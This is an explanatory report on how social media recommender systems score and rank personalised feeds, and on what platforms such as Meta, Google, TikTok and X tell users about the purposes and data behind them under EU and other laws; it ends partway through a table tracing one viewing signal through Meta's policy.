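# What platforms tell users about why their content is personalised

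## How personalised feeds work and where users are told about them

A personalised feed is a list of posts, videos, songs or products that an online service compiles separately for each user. Examples include TikTok's For You page, the Facebook feed and YouTube's home page. Software called a recommender system selects and orders the items. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, compare it to a newspaper editor who works for a single reader, choosing what to print and what to withhold. Unlike a newspaper reader, who can see the same choices in a neighbour's copy, the user of a feed has no second copy to compare.

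Most of what users know about how their feeds are selected comes from the service itself: its privacy policy, terms of service, help pages, settings menu and short notes on individual posts. Two EU laws govern much of what these texts must contain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the use of personal data in general. The Digital Services Act (DSA), fully applicable since February 2024, adds duties for online platforms. The heaviest apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

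### From signals to a sorted feed

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, found that the feeds of five quite different social platforms share one basic design, though companies differ in the details. The system collects signals, gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user would react to each, weights those predictions and sorts the posts by the result. The institute's own description combines some of these steps.

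A signal is a piece of data that the recommender system uses, such as a like, a search or the time a user spends on a video. Users give some signals on purpose, such as by following an account, and many more just by using the app. TikTok shows one video at a time and moves on only when the user swipes, so each swipe shows how long the user spent on that video. Other signals describe the post itself. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public page about the app's main feed, lists signals for carousels, which are posts with several images to swipe through. These include the number of cards in the post as well as the number the user views.

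No service can score everything it hosts each time someone opens the app, so the system first draws up a shortlist. The Knight First Amendment Institute puts its size at anywhere from hundreds of items to hundreds of thousands. A post may be shortlisted because the user follows its author, because a friend commented on it, or, when the user has no connection to it, because it resembles things they have watched before. The code that X published in 2026 for its For You feed has one source for posts from accounts the user follows and another for posts from a global pool.

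For each post on the shortlist, a statistical model then estimates the probability of each kind of reaction from the user, for example a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply. Meta says Instagram's predictions include the chances that the user will swipe through a whole carousel, skip the post or enjoy it. Meta infers enjoyment from likes, comments, reshares and time spent. YouTube predicts how long the user would watch and combines this with an estimate of how much they would value watching. Facebook also counts the engagement that other people might add if the user reshared the post.

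Under EU law, this prediction step counts as profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's interests or behaviour. Prediction also takes a lot of computing. *Instagram Explore*, an engineering account of the page where Instagram recommends posts from strangers, describes a light model and a much heavier one that can use data about a specific pairing of user and post. Because the heavy model strains the servers at busy times, the engineers run it for some users during off-peak hours, so those users see a ranking made before they opened the app.

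A set of probabilities doesn't yet give an order. One post may be likelier to get a like and another likelier to get a reply, and somebody has to decide how many likes a reply is worth. Companies settle this with weights, and the usual formula is short:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The formula for Instagram Explore adds the probabilities that a user will click or like a post, each with its own weight, then subtracts a weighted probability that the user will ask to see less of such posts. Meta's engineers call this the value model and treat it as an approximation of an item's value to the user. According to third-party documentation on Mintlify, X's formula has the same form, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* notes that X's documentation omits the size of the weights.

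A recommender system's ranking objective is the quantity it maximises, here the weighted sum. People inside the company choose it. The model can estimate from past behaviour how likely a reply is, but not how much a reply should count. Engineers tune the weights by experiment, but they still have to decide which result makes an experiment a success. The objective is also nearly always a proxy. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that platforms commonly aim to show people what they find interesting, which is hard to measure, so they use likes, comments or time in the app instead.

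Sorting posts by score produces most of the final feed. The service then makes some changes by hand or by rule, such as breaking up runs of posts from one author, inserting advertisements and sometimes promoting items for its own reasons. Leaked TikTok documents, which the institute quotes, describe "heating", where staff push chosen videos into For You feeds until they reach a certain number of views. So a feed that the service calls personalised can contain items that were not chosen using the user's profile.

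What the user does with the feed becomes the next round of signals. Knott and colleagues see a hazard in this loop. Because the system observes reactions only to items it has already chosen, it may keep confirming its earlier picture of the user and gradually narrow the feed. They pointed to theoretical work in which this happens, but wrote that the public had very little information about how recommender systems affect real users.

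### Two posts, two sets of weights

In an invented example, a service has two candidate posts for one user and predicts three reactions to each. For post A, the probabilities are 0.10 for a like, 0.01 for a reply and 0.60 for watching to the end. For post B, they are 0.20, 0.001 and 0.30. Post B is twice as likely to be liked, but post A is twice as likely to be watched to the end, so which one ranks higher depends on the weight the service gives each reaction.

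Suppose the company sets the weights at 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 2 for a completed view.

- Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) + (2 × 0.60) = 1.40
- Post B: (1 × 0.20) + (10 × 0.001) + (2 × 0.30) = 0.81

Post A goes on top. Now suppose the company changes the weights to 5, 1 and 0.5.

- Post A: (5 × 0.10) + (1 × 0.01) + (0.5 × 0.60) = 0.81
- Post B: (5 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.001) + (0.5 × 0.30) = 1.151

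Post B goes on top, although the user, the posts and the data are exactly as they were.

Post A ranks above Post B when 0.30 times the view weight plus 0.009 times the reply weight exceeds 0.10 times the like weight. Unless the reply weight is very large, the order depends on whether a completed view counts for more than about a third of a like. Doubling all three weights would not change the order, because only their ratios affect it.

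Even the ratios between weights can be misleading on their own. With the first set of weights, a reply counts ten times as much as a like and five times as much as a completed view. But replies are rare, so they contribute only 0.10 of post A's score of 1.40, while completed views contribute 1.20. A company that told its users "replies count most" would describe the weights correctly but mislead users about their feed.

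In this example, a typical explanation would read the same for both feeds, whether it listed only signals ("we use your likes, your replies and how long you watch") or the three predictions as well. Two companies could publish identical, accurate explanations and put opposite posts first.

### Five places where a registered user can look

New users usually see the privacy policy first, as a link at sign-up, before they have a feed. It sets out what personal data the service collects, what it uses them for, on what legal ground, and with whom it shares them. It naturally covers the first step in personalisation, the collection of signals, and includes a purpose statement, the sentence that gives the reason for using the data.

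The terms of service are the contract users accept with the company when they register, and they deal mostly with conduct, content and liability. Since the DSA, platforms in the EU must also use them to describe how they rank content. In the text that the Council of the EU published, Article 27 requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain and intelligible language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The requirement to give reasons comes closest to requiring disclosure of the weights, although a company can meet it without printing a number. Article 14 obliges companies to inform users of any significant change to the terms, which on its face includes a significant change to the description of the ranking.

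Help pages tend to be friendlier, and users don't have to accept them. Meta publishes a series of them about its AI systems. *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* explains the process in three steps: gather inventory, leverage signals and rank content. This is a system-level explanation, meaning it is the same for every user. It follows the real sequence closely but doesn't separate prediction from weighting in the third step, where posts that would "provide more value for you" appear higher up. In the example above, that phrase could describe either order.

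A post-level explanation is a short reason attached to one item, such as TikTok's "Why this video", which the user opens from a menu on the video. It is the only one of the five that deals with a particular choice the system has made. Article 26 of the DSA requires something similar for advertisements. Users must be able to reach, directly from the ad, meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who sees it. The DSA has no matching rule for ordinary posts, so a platform that explains them individually goes beyond what Article 27 requires.

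Platforms also tell users about personalisation through their settings menus, where every label makes a claim about what will happen when the user presses it. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes a "Not Interested" option on each post, after which the system will try to filter out similar content, and a "Tune Your Algorithm" feature, where users enter the kinds of content they want more or less of. Very large platforms must also offer a feed that is not ordered by a profile of the user, such as a chronological one. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over whether a user's choice of such a feed lasts.

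People who use a service without logging in can normally still read its privacy policy, terms and help pages. But the service has no account history for them, so any personalisation has to rest on information from the browser or phone, such as a cookie, a rough location or the videos watched in that session. Their settings may last only as long as the cookie that stores them. Their right to see their own data is also harder to use, because under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to identify the person need not answer an access request unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

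The DSA's protection does not depend on having an account. Its duties are owed to the "recipient of the service", and Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) stress in *The EU Digital Services Act* that this term broadly covers any person or company that uses the service, including advertisers. A visitor who only watches is also a recipient. A registered user additionally has a contract, a stable identity through which to exercise rights, and a place to store choices, while the company gets a much longer record of signals.

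### What the law requires

The two EU laws attach their information to different moments. Under Article 13 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's formal title, a company that collects data from a person must give its notice at the time it obtains them. If it later wants to use the data for another purpose, it must inform the person before it starts, as Data Protection Commission's *The right to be informed (transparency) (Article 13 & 14 GDPR)*, a guide from the Irish regulator, explains. The DSA's account of the ranking sits in the terms, where users can consult it whenever they like and where few have an obvious occasion to. Information about an advertisement arrives with the advertisement. By then, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the platform may already have processed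 the data behind it. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's data protection authorities.)

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In the same guidelines, the board does not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system can count as such a decision, particularly when the consequences for the person are serious.

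| Law | Provision | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Article 5 | Use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, for specified purposes, and be able to demonstrate it |
| GDPR | Article 13 | When collecting data from a person, give notice of purposes, legal ground, recipients, storage period and rights |
| GDPR | Article 14 | Give similar notice when the data come from elsewhere, normally within a month at the latest |
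| GDPR | Article 15 | On request, give people a copy of their data and information about its use |
| GDPR | Article 22 | With exceptions, take no solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person |
| DSA | Article 14 | State in the terms any restrictions on users' content, including the use of algorithms in moderation |
| DSA | Article 26 | Label each ad, name who is behind it and give its main targeting parameters; no ads based on profiling with sensitive data |
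| DSA | Article 27 | Set out in the terms the main parameters of recommender systems and any options to change them |
| DSA | Article 34 | Very large platforms: assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks from recommender systems |
| DSA | Article 37 | Very large platforms: pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| DSA | Article 38 | Very large platforms: offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system |
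| United States | Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5; state laws | Make no deceptive statements to consumers, privacy policies included; in California, give notice at or before collection; New York and California have also passed limits on personalised feeds for minors |
| United Kingdom | UK GDPR; Online Safety Act 2023 | Give privacy notices like those in the EU; assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, taking algorithms into account |
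| China | Personal Information Protection Law (2021); algorithmic recommendation provisions (2022) | Tell users conspicuously about algorithmic recommendation, publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms, and let users switch it off or choose an option without personal characteristics |

Two pending EU proposals could change parts of this table. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced the member states' position on a package that would amend the GDPR. The member states must now negotiate the package with the European Parliament. In November the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes how the act would extend the DSA's ban on manipulative interface design from online platforms to every trader with an online interface, and restrict advertising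 based on profiling of minors. The act would apply twelve months after entering into force, but neither Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on it yet.

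## What platforms say personalisation is for

Large services usually state the purpose of personalisation in a sentence or two, followed by examples. These statements mention and omit much the same things.

### Seven statements side by side

Most of the services state the purpose of personalisation in their main privacy policy. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers Facebook and Instagram, and Google's *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers YouTube and Google's other services. Snap's *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers Snapchat, and Spotify's *Privacy Policy* (2026) applies to listeners in the United States. Netflix keeps older versions of its privacy statement online, and the one quoted here already covers games and the plan with advertisements. X lists its purposes in a table that supplements its policy. TikTok gives its reasons for each kind of data on a page about privacy and security.

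| Service | Date | Words about personalisation | What the words name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | 16 December 2025 | "provide you personalized experiences on and across the Meta Company Products" | A personal experience, ads included |
| YouTube | 2 April 2026 | "Provide personalized services, including content and ads" | Personal services, ads included |
| TikTok | Undated | "recommend more relevant content" | Relevance |
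| X | Undated | "Content display, recommendations, and ranking" | Operating the service |
| Snapchat | 21 September 2026 | "more relevant and interesting content" | Relevance |
| Spotify | 1 July 2026 | "personalize your account including your content recommendations" | Providing the service |
| Netflix | Undated older version | "we think will be of interest to you" | Relevance |

Companies revise these texts often. ConductAtlas, a service that logs changes to company policies, records later versions of Google's policy dated 26 May and 1 October 2026. X (2025) announced its current policy about a month before it took effect on 15 January 2026.

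The aim that companies name most readily is relevance. Snap gives the fullest account, explaining that someone who watches a lot of sport and skips make-up tips will get sport. Netflix refers to titles "we think" will interest the user, which makes clear that the judgement is its own. In its 2016 *Privacy Statement*, the company promised titles it thought "will be enjoyable". The two promises differ, because people can be interested in things they do not enjoy, but a customer would struggle to hold Netflix to either.

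X and Spotify list recommendations as part of the service, in the same entry as setting up an account, and give no reason of this kind. Meta and Google's stated purpose is nearly circular, since they say they personalise in order to provide something personal. Meta adds that its systems work out a user's interests and preferences in the process, which describes the method but not the reason.

Meta, Google and Snap openly say that they personalise ads as well as content. Meta and Google describe both under one purpose, so the same sentence covers the choice of a friend's holiday photo and a hotel ad. Snap has a separate heading for ads, but its own example involves both. If a saved photo contains a dog, Snap infers that the user likes dogs and may then show them dog videos and dog food ads.

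None of the seven statements gives increasing time in the app as a reason for ordering a feed, and time spent appears only as data. Meta lists the "time, frequency and duration" of a person's activity among the information it uses to personalise. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, found that TikTok's new US policy had added duration and frequency of use to the data it collects.

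Revenue is a minor part of these explanations. X says that advertising revenue allows it to support and improve its services. Spotify says that data from outside merchants helps it calculate the commissions they owe. Meta tells users that it uses their data to count users, check its metrics and meet its reporting duties to shareholders, but it lists these uses under "Business intelligence and analytics", a separate purpose from the one that covers the feed.

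### What a purpose has to do in law

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. If it wants to use the data for a new purpose without consent or a specific law that allows it, it must weigh the factors in Article 6(4), including the link between the old and new purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the people concerned.

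A stated purpose therefore determines which data a company needs, how long it may keep them and whether it must go back to the user before using them for something new. *Confusing by Design* (Ausloos and Verdoodt, 2021), a study of TikTok's privacy policy for the European consumer organisation BEUC, starts from the requirement that a company have an explicit and legitimate purpose and that the data be necessary for it. That test is hard to apply to "a personalised experience", because almost any fact about a person could help to personalise something. For example, Meta's policy lists nearly the same data under personalisation as under shareholder reporting and research for social good, and it begins each list by telling users that the data "could include any of the following".

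European regulators saw this difficulty before the GDPR existed. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the Article 29 Working Party, the body of national authorities that preceded the EDPB, gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. Its 2018 *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (WP260) list "We may use your personal data to offer personalised services" as an example of poor practice, because it is unclear what the personalisation involves. The guidelines also advise against words such as "may", "might" and "often", which leave readers unsure whether the company does what it describes.

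The guidelines pair poor examples with better ones. In one of the better examples, a shop tells customers that it will keep their shopping history and use details of past purchases to suggest other products. That sentence identifies the data, what the company does with them and what the customer will see as a result. Snap's sports example comes close. Google's examples include all three but describe only what could happen. Depending on the user's settings, for instance, Google Play "could use" the videos someone has watched on YouTube to suggest apps.

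WP260 is guidance, although the EDPB endorsed it in 2018 and regulators rely on it. A company can also fairly reply that the short sentence is only a heading, and that the guidelines recommend layered notices, with the detail one click down. That reply works if the detail explains the heading. Under Meta's heading is a list of the places where personalisation happens (feeds, ads, suggestions), followed by the long list of data, but the text doesn't explain what the company is trying to achieve with either.

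Regulators sometimes fine platforms for unclear statements. According to The Express Tribune's *Netflix fined €4.75 million by Dutch watchdog over data privacy violations*, the Dutch data protection authority found that Netflix had not adequately informed customers how it used their data. Netflix has since rewritten its statement.

### How much a broad purpose can absorb

A company rarely needs to change a broadly worded purpose when it adds new products or kinds of data. Facebook's 2019 *Data Policy* had the heading "Provide, personalize and improve our Products", and Meta's present policy has the same heading with the word "To" in front. In the years between, the company built an AI assistant. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes how Meta brought the assistant under its privacy policy in December 2025, which let it use people's prompts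 and the replies for personalisation. Naidu works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in platforms' terms. What someone tells an assistant can be far more intimate than a like, but Meta could use it for a purpose that users had accepted years before.

In its policy, Google promises to ask for consent before using information for any purpose the policy doesn't cover. This promise offers little protection, because the policy already covers a purpose as broad as "personalized services, including content and ads".

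A specific exclusion did restrict Google. In the April 2026 version, Google told users that it did not base personalised ads on their content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. On 17 October, ConductAtlas logged a new feature that lets people opt in to having those services inform both their content and their ads. To its credit, Google asked first, and it had to address the change openly because it had told users outright that it didn't use this content for personalised ads. One sentence about what a company will not do can be more useful than the whole purpose statement to a user who wants to know the limits.

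Snap promises not to use private messages between friends for personalisation or ads. Its purpose statement alone would permit that use, since a person's messages are among the best guides to their interests.

In its 2020 index, Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that scores companies on what they disclose, tried to measure companies' purpose statements. *P5. Purpose for collecting, inferring, and sharing user information* has five questions: whether a company gives a purpose for each type of data it collects, for each type it infers and for each type it shares; whether it explains why it combines data from its different services; and whether it commits to using data only for the original purpose.

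Of the fourteen digital platforms, Tencent scored highest, with 65 out of 100, and Yandex lowest, with 20. Alibaba and Twitter scored 60, Google 50, Facebook 48 and Amazon 30. The average was about 43. Amazon scored zero on two questions, one about inferred data and one about keeping to the original purpose.

These scores are out of date, because Ranking Digital Rights published another scorecard of large technology companies in 2022 and the companies have since rewritten their policies more than once. The index also measured only whether a company stated a purpose for each kind of data, so a firm that wrote "to personalise your experience" beside every item could have done well on most of the questions.

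### What the companies tell engineers and investors

Companies are much more definite when they describe the same systems to other audiences. YouTube engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin explained in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016) that the ranking objective was usually a simple function of how long they expected the user to watch each video shown. They preferred this to predicted clicks because clicks reward misleading titles. An internal document by TikTok's engineers, which the *New York Times* reported on in December 2021, gave the company's ultimate goal as more daily users and named retention and time spent as the two things to pursue to reach it.

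On Meta's July 2025 earnings call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent on Facebook by 5 per cent and on Instagram by 6 per cent in a single quarter. In the same passage, he credited AI with showing people content they would find interesting and useful.

The Knight First Amendment Institute connects these objectives to how each company sells advertising. Video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers by the number of people who see an ad, so they gain when users stay longer. Facebook and X more often charge for an action, such as a click or a purchase, so they gain when users interact. The institute concludes that feeds serve "advertisers first and users second". The match between pricing and objectives is suggestive, but it doesn't by itself show that one caused the other, since people also use video apps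 and discussion sites differently.

These objectives do not necessarily contradict the purpose statements, because watching a video to the end is decent evidence that it interested the viewer. But the same number also measures what the company sells. As long as interest and viewing time rise together, an outsider cannot tell which one the company puts first. Cases where they diverge can test this, and there is some evidence on each side.

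In January 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had shown fewer viral videos because the company thought this was better for people, and that the change had reduced use by roughly 50 million hours a day. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2021 that he did not set his feed teams goals for increasing the time people spend. In October 2023 a group of US states sued Meta, alleging, based on internal documents, that the company had pursued such goals. The 2018 episode shows that Meta can give up time spent for something else, but not how often it does so. A company may also accept fewer hours in one quarter if it expects a better feed to keep people for years.

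### Fifteen objectives besides good advice

Time and advertising are only two of the things a platform might want from a ranking. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that could make a platform's recommendations differ from "independent advice", which is roughly what a well-informed adviser with no stake in the outcome would suggest.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
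| Immediate value | Income from other sellers' transactions; sales of the platform's own offers; capturing more of the user's gain; sponsored recommendations; creating space for ads; learning users' preferences |
| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; making users dependent on the company's other products; preserving the platform's position as the gateway |
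| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety of the platform |

The list is useful partly because it includes welfare and safety, which many would accept as good reasons for a platform to depart from what a user's behaviour suggests. For example, a platform may hide graphic videos from people who would watch them. Companies do tell users about this kind of decision. TikTok (2023) explained in a post about its For You feed that some videos, such as those of graphic medical procedures, may not be eligible for recommendation.

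In the same newsroom post, TikTok says it sometimes shows people videos that do not match their known interests. One reason it gives is variety for the viewer. Another is to learn more about what a wider range of people like, which helps it serve other users. Franck and Peitz call this preference learning, a purpose that the word "relevant" does not suggest. A viewer who sees an unexpected video may be taking part in a small test, though few users are likely to read the post that explains this.

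The statements also mention advertising and sponsored items. The second group, objectives whose benefits come later, is nearly absent. Meta comes closest to stating one when it gives "a seamless, consistent and richer" experience across its apps as a reason for sharing data between them. A user could read that as a convenience or as a way of making it harder to leave.

Users cannot work out a platform's unstated objectives by watching their feeds. Franck and Peitz describe an inferential gap between the design of a recommender system and the aims behind it. In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, which followed in October, they note that observed differences in ranking do not by themselves reveal their cause. A video may rank first because the user will love it, or because it is long enough for two advertisements. Only the company knows which, so its purpose statement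 matters more than its length suggests.

Even a platform that wants only to match people with what suits them still has a decision to make. The October paper shows this with a rule for ranking products:

score = match value − α × price

Match value is the platform's estimate of what the product is worth to this user, and α (alpha) is a number the platform chooses. Suppose one lamp is worth 30 to the user and costs 20, while a second is worth 24 and costs 10. With α at 0, price has no effect and the first lamp ranks higher, 30 to 24. With α at 1, the score is the lamp's worth to the user minus its price, and the second lamp ranks higher, 14 to 10. The second lamp ranks higher whenever α is above 0.6.

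Franck and Peitz tie α to whose interests count. Let λ (lambda) be the weight on the buyer's gain and 1 − λ the weight on the seller's profit, and suppose every seller has the same costs c. Writing v for match value and p for price, the platform ranks by

λ(v − p) + (1 − λ)(p − c) = λv − (2λ − 1)p − (1 − λ)c

Dividing by λ and dropping the last term, which is the same for every product, leaves v − αp, where α = 2 − 1/λ. α is 0 when buyer and seller have equal weight, so the ranking ignores price, and 1 when the buyer has all the weight. In the example, the cheaper lamp comes first only when the buyer's share of the weight is above about 71 per cent.

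A shop could truthfully describe either ranking as the most relevant products for you. Users of a free social feed give time instead of money, and none of the seven statements makes clear whether the ranking treats that time as a loss to them, a sign of interest or a gain to the company.

### The case for short purposes

Platforms have respectable reasons for explaining personalisation the way they do. Relevance is a real aim, and the economists Franck and Peitz agree that it has value. They argue that an unfiltered list of everything available would be useless as a standard of comparison, because selecting and ordering are part of what the platform provides. They add that one recommendation practice can serve several purposes, so naming only one is artificial.

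The objectives also change. TikTok says it keeps reassessing the factors and weights behind its recommendations, and the YouTube engineers wrote in 2016 that they were constantly tuning theirs in live experiments. A purpose statement that tracked every adjustment would need updating within days, and users would learn to ignore the update notices.

These points are a better defence of leaving out the weights than of leaving out the kind of objective. YouTube's formula has changed many times, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, it still included predicted watching years after the 2016 paper. The statement "We try to predict which videos you will watch for longest" would have stayed broadly true throughout and been informative to users.

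The argument from many aims has a similar weakness, because companies easily list several aims when the law pushes them to. X has separate rows for different advertising uses of data, including ads based on data from X itself, ads that also use partners' data, and measuring how well ads work. It has no separate row for ranking posts, which it mentions only within two broader rows.

A precise statement can also mislead. If Meta told people that it ranks for time spent, most would conclude that it does not care whether they enjoy that time, which is false as far as anyone can tell. A fuller statement would include both aims and explain what happens when they conflict. Companies have a clear reason to avoid publishing one, since plaintiffs' lawyers would quote it against them.

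### Is personalisation part of the contract?

If selecting and ordering content is part of the service, a company may argue that it can profile people for that purpose without their permission. This has been the most expensive argument over personalisation in Europe so far. The GDPR lets companies use personal data only on one of six legal grounds. Three matter here: the user consents, the use is necessary to perform a contract with the user, or the company has a legitimate interest that the user's own interests do not override. Users can withdraw consent and can object to processing based on legitimate interests. Under the contract ground they can do neither without closing their account, so it is the most attractive of the three to a company.

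When the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, Facebook and Instagram asked users to accept new terms that described a personalised service, including advertisements. Meta then relied on this contract as its legal ground for processing users' data. The Austrian privacy group noyb immediately filed complaints. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which is Meta's lead regulator because the company's European base is in Dublin, accepted in its draft decisions that Meta could in principle use the contract ground. Ten other national authorities objected, and the EDPB overruled the Irish regulator in December 2022. It found that people join a social network mainly to communicate and that the contract can be performed without behavioural advertising. The Irish regulator fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram.

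Part of those fines concerned the texts themselves. The Irish regulator had found, without correction from the EDPB, that users could not clearly tell what Meta did with their data, for what purposes and on what legal ground.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in July 2023, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Facebook in 2019 to stop combining data from its other services and from outside websites with users' accounts without their consent. The court held that a company can justify processing personal data as necessary for a contract only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to something integral to the contract, so that the contract's main subject could not be achieved without it. It is not enough for the processing to be useful or mentioned in the terms. The court also doubted that improving the product could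 justify processing on such a scale as a legitimate interest, and it ruled out personalised advertising on that ground without the user's consent.

In a passage that covers content as well as ads, the court accepted that personalised content is useful to the user. But it found that personalisation did not appear necessary for offering a social network, since the company could provide an equivalent alternative without it. The court left the final decision to the German judges who had referred the case, but they never made one because Meta withdrew its appeal in 2024 and the authority closed the proceedings.

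Later developments were almost entirely about advertising. Meta had changed the legal basis for its ads to legitimate interests in April 2023, and by November it had switched to consent, offering Europeans a choice between accepting personalised ads and paying for a subscription. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, because the offer lacked a free version that used less personal data. That December the Commission announced that Meta would give users in the EU a choice of less personalised ads from January 2026.

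TikTok met a similar objection when it planned to personalise ads on the ground of legitimate interests. Euroconsumers' *TikTok's new policy of targeting advertising without consent must be stopped* pointed out that TikTok already had a less invasive way to advertise, since its privacy policy provided for showing non-personalised ads to all users.

The legal basis for personalising feeds remains unsettled, and companies choose different ones. X still relies on contractual necessity for recommendations and ranking in Europe. But it relies on legitimate interests to infer a person's interests, age and gender, and lists ranking the timeline among the uses of those inferences. European users of X may therefore object to the inferences used in ranking but not to the ranking itself. Spotify's *GDPR Article 15 Information* also uses both grounds, citing the contract for troubleshooting and legitimate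 interests for keeping the service running.

In a narrower case, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that TikTok could not rely on the contract ground for children under 13, whose data it had processed without their parents' consent.

The EDPB's 2019 guidelines on contracts for online services offer the most practical test. The board wrote that personalised content can be an intrinsic part of a service, depending on the kind of service, how the company promotes it and what the average user expects. If a company personalises to increase engagement, and personalisation is not integral to using the service, it needs a legal basis other than the contract. Under that test, a music service that sells itself on its recommendations has a fair claim, and a stronger one than a social network that began as a way to follow friends. The social network's case depends on whether it personalises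 to increase engagement, an objective its purpose statement leaves out.

Article 38 of the DSA makes it even harder for the largest platforms to claim that profiling is indispensable, because they must already offer a feed that works without it. They can answer that this feed is a poorer product, and the answer has some force for TikTok, where few people open the app to see accounts they follow. But the court asked whether the alternative was equivalent, and that depends a good deal on how well the platform chooses to build it.

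## What platforms say about the data they use

Platforms describe their data at much greater length than their purposes for using it. Feeds draw on four kinds of data: what users provide, such as a birthday or a post; what the service observes, such as how long they watch a video; what other companies send; and what the service infers, such as that someone likes dogs. Platforms describe the first two kinds fairly exactly, are vaguer about data from other companies, and often say nothing about what they infer.

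The GDPR partly explains this pattern. When a company collects data from the person, Article 13 requires it to state its purposes and the recipients, but not to list the data. When the data comes from elsewhere, Article 14 does require the company to state the categories of data. Neither article clearly covers inferences, because the company produces them itself. Most large platforms still publish lists of the data they use.

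### What users provide and what platforms observe

Meta's list of the data it may use to personalise its products has 20 entries. Nine cover the user's activity, nine cover the device, one covers friends and other connections, and one covers everything Meta receives from other companies.

The data that users provide, such as posts, comments and hashtags, are easy to recognise. Meta lists them together with data it observes, such as time spent watching, under the heading "Your activity and information you provide", although users choose to hand over only the first kind.

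Meta links all 20 data entries to personalisation, including whether the user's mouse is moving. Meta explains that mouse movement can help to tell humans from bots, which is a security use, and the same entry appears in its lists for most other purposes. Users cannot tell which of the 20 entries shape their feed.

Platforms often add observed data when they rewrite their policies. In *TikTok expands data collection in Europe, the United Kingdom and Switzerland*, Duong (2025) reported that TikTok would collect precise locations from 30 November 2025, whereas earlier versions of its policy had allowed only approximate ones. The new policy also allowed TikTok to collect what people do on websites opened in its built-in browser. Duong and Naidu noted that TikTok's US policy of January 2026 added the same browser activity, along with conversations with AI features and information from sellers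 and payment providers. Someone who opens a pharmacy's website from a video may think they have left TikTok, but the policy lets TikTok record what they do there.

### Data from other companies

Meta explains its single entry for outside data more fully in its *United States Regional Privacy Notice* (2025). It tells American users that advertisers, app developers and publishers send it information about the websites people visit, the games they play and the things they buy. Meta also gets records of people's "online and offline actions" from data providers. Some of this information is about people who have no Meta account.

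In June 2026, Meta announced a new use for the data other businesses share with it, which it had until then used for ads. *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) explained that the data would also shape people's feeds and the replies of Meta's AI assistant, so someone who had bought a tent online might see more camping videos. The change began in July in the US and several other countries, and eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) reported it under way on 30 July. The Italian site Punto Informatico reported in *Meta usa i dati esterni per l'AI e il feed* that Europe was excluded for the time being.

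Meta's privacy policy, however, had covered this use since at least December 2025. Its 20 entries for personalisation, which apply to the Facebook and Instagram feeds as well as to ads, already included information from "partners, vendors and third parties". Yet a Meta spokesperson told The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Will Use Your Activity On Other Websites To Personalize Your Feeds* (2026), that the company had previously tailored content only by activity in its own apps. A careful reader of the policy in January 2026 would have wrongly thought that their purchases elsewhere might already be shaping their feed.

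Meta says only that its data "could include" these entries, so the list is accurate about what Meta allows itself to use. Most readers will take it as a description of what Meta does use, and the June announcement shows how much the two can differ.

Meta also withdrew a setting that let people disconnect outside data from their accounts, but kept one that controls whether the data personalise what they see. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that switching off the remaining setting does not stop Meta from collecting the data.

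Google has also changed its wording on outside data. Duong (2026), in *YouTube uses ad services to analyse data from other sites and apps*, found that the policy covering YouTube now names Google Ads among the services involved, where it previously mentioned only Google Analytics. The new version also replaces "collected" with "shared" in places, which makes Google sound more like a recipient of the data than a collector.

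### Following one signal through Meta's policy

Meta's policy and its US notice cover each stage of what may happen after an American user watches a 40-second Instagram video about back pain to the end.

| Stage | What Meta writes | What the user still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | It collects the types of content people view and "the time, frequency, and duration" of their activities | Whether it records seconds for each video or only time in the app |
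| Purpose | Time and duration are on the list of data for personalising its products | Whether it uses them for this user's feed |
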